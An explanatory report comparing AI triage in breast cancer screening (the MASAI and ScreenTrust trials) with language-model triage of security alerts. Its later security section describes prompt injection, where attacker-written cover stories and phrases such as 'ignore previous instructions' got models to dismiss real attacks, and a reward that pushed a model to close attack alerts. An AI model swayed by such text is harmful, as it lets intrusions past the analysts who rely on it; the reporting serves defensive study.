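The strongest test of machine triage is Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that one radiologist read mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The software also gave the radiologists decision support.

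The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports interim results for the first 80,033 women. The later results come from a position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, interim | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Women recalled for more tests, interim | 2.2% | 2.0% |
| False-positive rate, interim | 1.5% | 1.5% |
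| Cancers found per 1,000 women, later | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Reading workload, later | 44% lower | |
| Interval cancers, later | 12% lower | |

The interim difference in cancers found was just short of statistical significance. Finding more cancers isn't always an improvement, because some would never have harmed the woman. But most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes.

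Interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings, are a better measure of missed cancers. The 12% reduction could be due to chance. But the trial was designed to show that AI support was not meaningfully worse than double reading, so the result is still good evidence that the radiologists could safely do less reading.

MASAI tested triage on the general screening population, where fewer than 1 woman in 100 has cancer. It reduced the number of readings, but in the interim results there were still about 2.5 false recalls for every cancer found, compared with 2.9 under double reading. If every reading took equally long, a 44% reduction would mean about 12% of mammograms received a second reading. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show what would happen if software alone dismissed the low-scoring ones. It also can't separate the benefit of triage from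 the benefit of decision support.

Evidence from Norway suggests that the software and radiologists miss some of the same cancers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the version used in MASAI with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%. Both versions gave it to about 45% of interval cancers, so the update did not help with the cancers radiologists miss. Some interval cancers leave no visible sign on the earlier mammogram, so better software could not catch all of them.

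Even 45% could be valuable if people followed up those scores. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. A high AI score sent the mammogram to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. The two radiologists and the AI together did better than the usual two radiologists alone. This arrangement gives people more to review, and it helps only if the software and the radiologists miss different cancers.

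### Language models that sort security alerts

Large language models can read an alert, search the logs for related activity and decide whether an analyst should see it, but some early tests of this were very small. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) reports perfect results on six made-up alerts. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) used 135 alerts in two sets. In the first set, Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognised all 50 real alerts and wrongly passed 4 of the 50 false ones. In the second, GPT-5 recognised four of the five real alerts, which is consistent with a true hit rate of about 30% to 99%.

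In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test on recorded network activity with simulated attacks. They tried five common ways of organising a model's reasoning, all with GPT-4.1. Each missed between 40% and 70% of the attack alerts.

The models dismissed real attacks partly because their searches found nothing. One method, ReAct, dismissed 99% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, but 30% when they returned some. Having the same model review its decisions with the same notes is a poor substitute for an independent filter, because it introduced more errors than it fixed. One self-review method corrected 16 decisions but made 79 correct ones wrong, and another corrected 25 but made 132 wrong.

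The five methods also shared many errors. All five missed 26 of the 225 attack alerts, compared with about 9 expected if their errors had been independent.

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system in which one model instance investigates an alert, another challenges its conclusion without seeing its reasoning, and a third decides whether to escalate the alert. The system requires stronger evidence to dismiss an alert than to escalate one. It missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts and wrongly escalated about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones. If those rates carried over to the example with 90 true and 3,280 false alerts, about 126 alerts would remain, with a PPV of 69%. At 11 cents per alert, the model would cost about $370 a day and save more than 270 hours of review.

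We have good reason to doubt that these results would carry over. In the test, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules about web server errors, and neither rule produced a harmless alert. Escalating every alert from those two rules would have caught more attacks than the new system, with no false alerts. The system did well on a second set of 337 alerts, missing one attack, but that set came from the same family of recordings.

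Canale ran similar tests in his simulated network. Language models removed about 90% of the false alerts, but they also removed every alert for 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks that the detectors had found. At those rates, the example would be left with about 330 false alerts and 51 to 62 of the 90 real events. Raising the detector's threshold until 330 false alerts remained would keep about 72 of the real events, so the owner would be better off without the language model.

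None of these tests had a base rate close to the 0.008% of alerts linked to successful attacks in Illinois.

| Test | Alerts | Share that were real |
|---|---|---|
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, first set | 100 | 50% |
| *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, second set | 35 | 14% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, main set | 1,247 | 18% |
| Tsegai and colleagues, second set | 337 | 6% |
| Canale, triage test | 114 | 57% |

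Attacks caused 18% of the alerts in Tsegai and colleagues' main set. That share looks more realistic if failed attacks are counted as attacks, since they caused 27% of the Illinois alerts. But 220 of their 225 attack alerts were about scans of a website, and the Illinois centre blocked most scans automatically. A system that correctly sends such alerts to analysts might add to their workload.

At the Illinois base rate, a model that passed every true alert but, like Claude, also passed 8% of false ones would have a PPV of about 0.1%. It could still be useful, because it would remove 92% of the false alerts. But a test with 50 false alerts can't distinguish a false-positive rate of 1 in 1,000 from one of 1 in 100, though the second rate would let through ten times as many false alerts.

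Attackers can also write some of the text that the model reads. Canale let an automated attacker see the model's verdicts and try again. Commands such as "ignore previous instructions" rarely worked, but cover stories did, such as a claim that engineers had authorised a tool for an urgent repair. Within eight attempts, the attacker got the weaker of two models to dismiss 56% of the attacks it hadn't already dismissed. The stronger model dismissed 17% after one attempt, and that share didn't rise over the next three.

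Training can also make a model close more alerts for real attacks. Canale rewarded a small model for correct decisions, but the main part of the reward favored closing any alert with less than a 40% chance of being an attack. With the costs in the workload example, that cutoff should be 0.02%. After this training, the model closed 43–86% of alerts for unfamiliar types of attack, up from 36%. Canale thinks the reward may explain the increase but could not test this directly.

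He got better results by limiting what the model could decide. A fixed rule sent the riskiest alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close other alerts only when its confidence was high. In the first three simulated networks, these limits cut false alerts from 17.8 to 5.8 a day without losing any attack the detectors had found. In three more networks, the model lost four of the attacks the detectors had found.

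### Checking what the machine did not flag

Alerts may fall because the detector is missing more events. A team can measure those misses directly by reviewing some of the items that no alert flagged, although a random sample is very inefficient when events are rare. Inserting known events into the review queue, as in the probe trials, measures only what reviewers miss.

The detector in the example misses 10 of the 100 real events each day. About 7 of these are among the 11,600 items that score just below the threshold, and the other 3 are among the remaining 985,000. Suppose the team checks 1,160 unflagged items a day.

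| Where the sample comes from | Missed events found |
|---|---|
| All unflagged items | 1 every 86 days |
| Items just below the threshold | 2 every 3 days |

Either sample would add about 97 hours of review a day, a third more than the alerts already require. The team could spend a tenth of that time on items from just below the threshold and still find a missed event about every two weeks. Since the team knows what share of those items it checked, it can scale up the result to estimate how many events it missed there. But a new kind of attack might score very low, so the team would also need some random checks of lower-scoring items, which would rarely find anything.

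In some fields, missed events come to light without extra review. MASAI could use interval cancers as a measure of misses because a growing tumour usually causes symptoms. For *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021) went back to the earlier mammograms of 429 women with such cancers, and two radiologists judged whether each cancer had been visible. In computer security, however, an intruder who copies a database and leaves may never be noticed.

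People who check unflagged items also need evidence that the detector didn't have, or they may repeat its mistakes. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustMRI, a randomised trial that invited women whose mammograms had been judged clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%. One group receives an MRI scan to look for cancers the mammograms missed, and the other doesn't. The trial mainly tests whether fewer women in the MRI group have advanced breast cancer within 27 months, which would show that finding the missed cancers early had been worth the extra scans.
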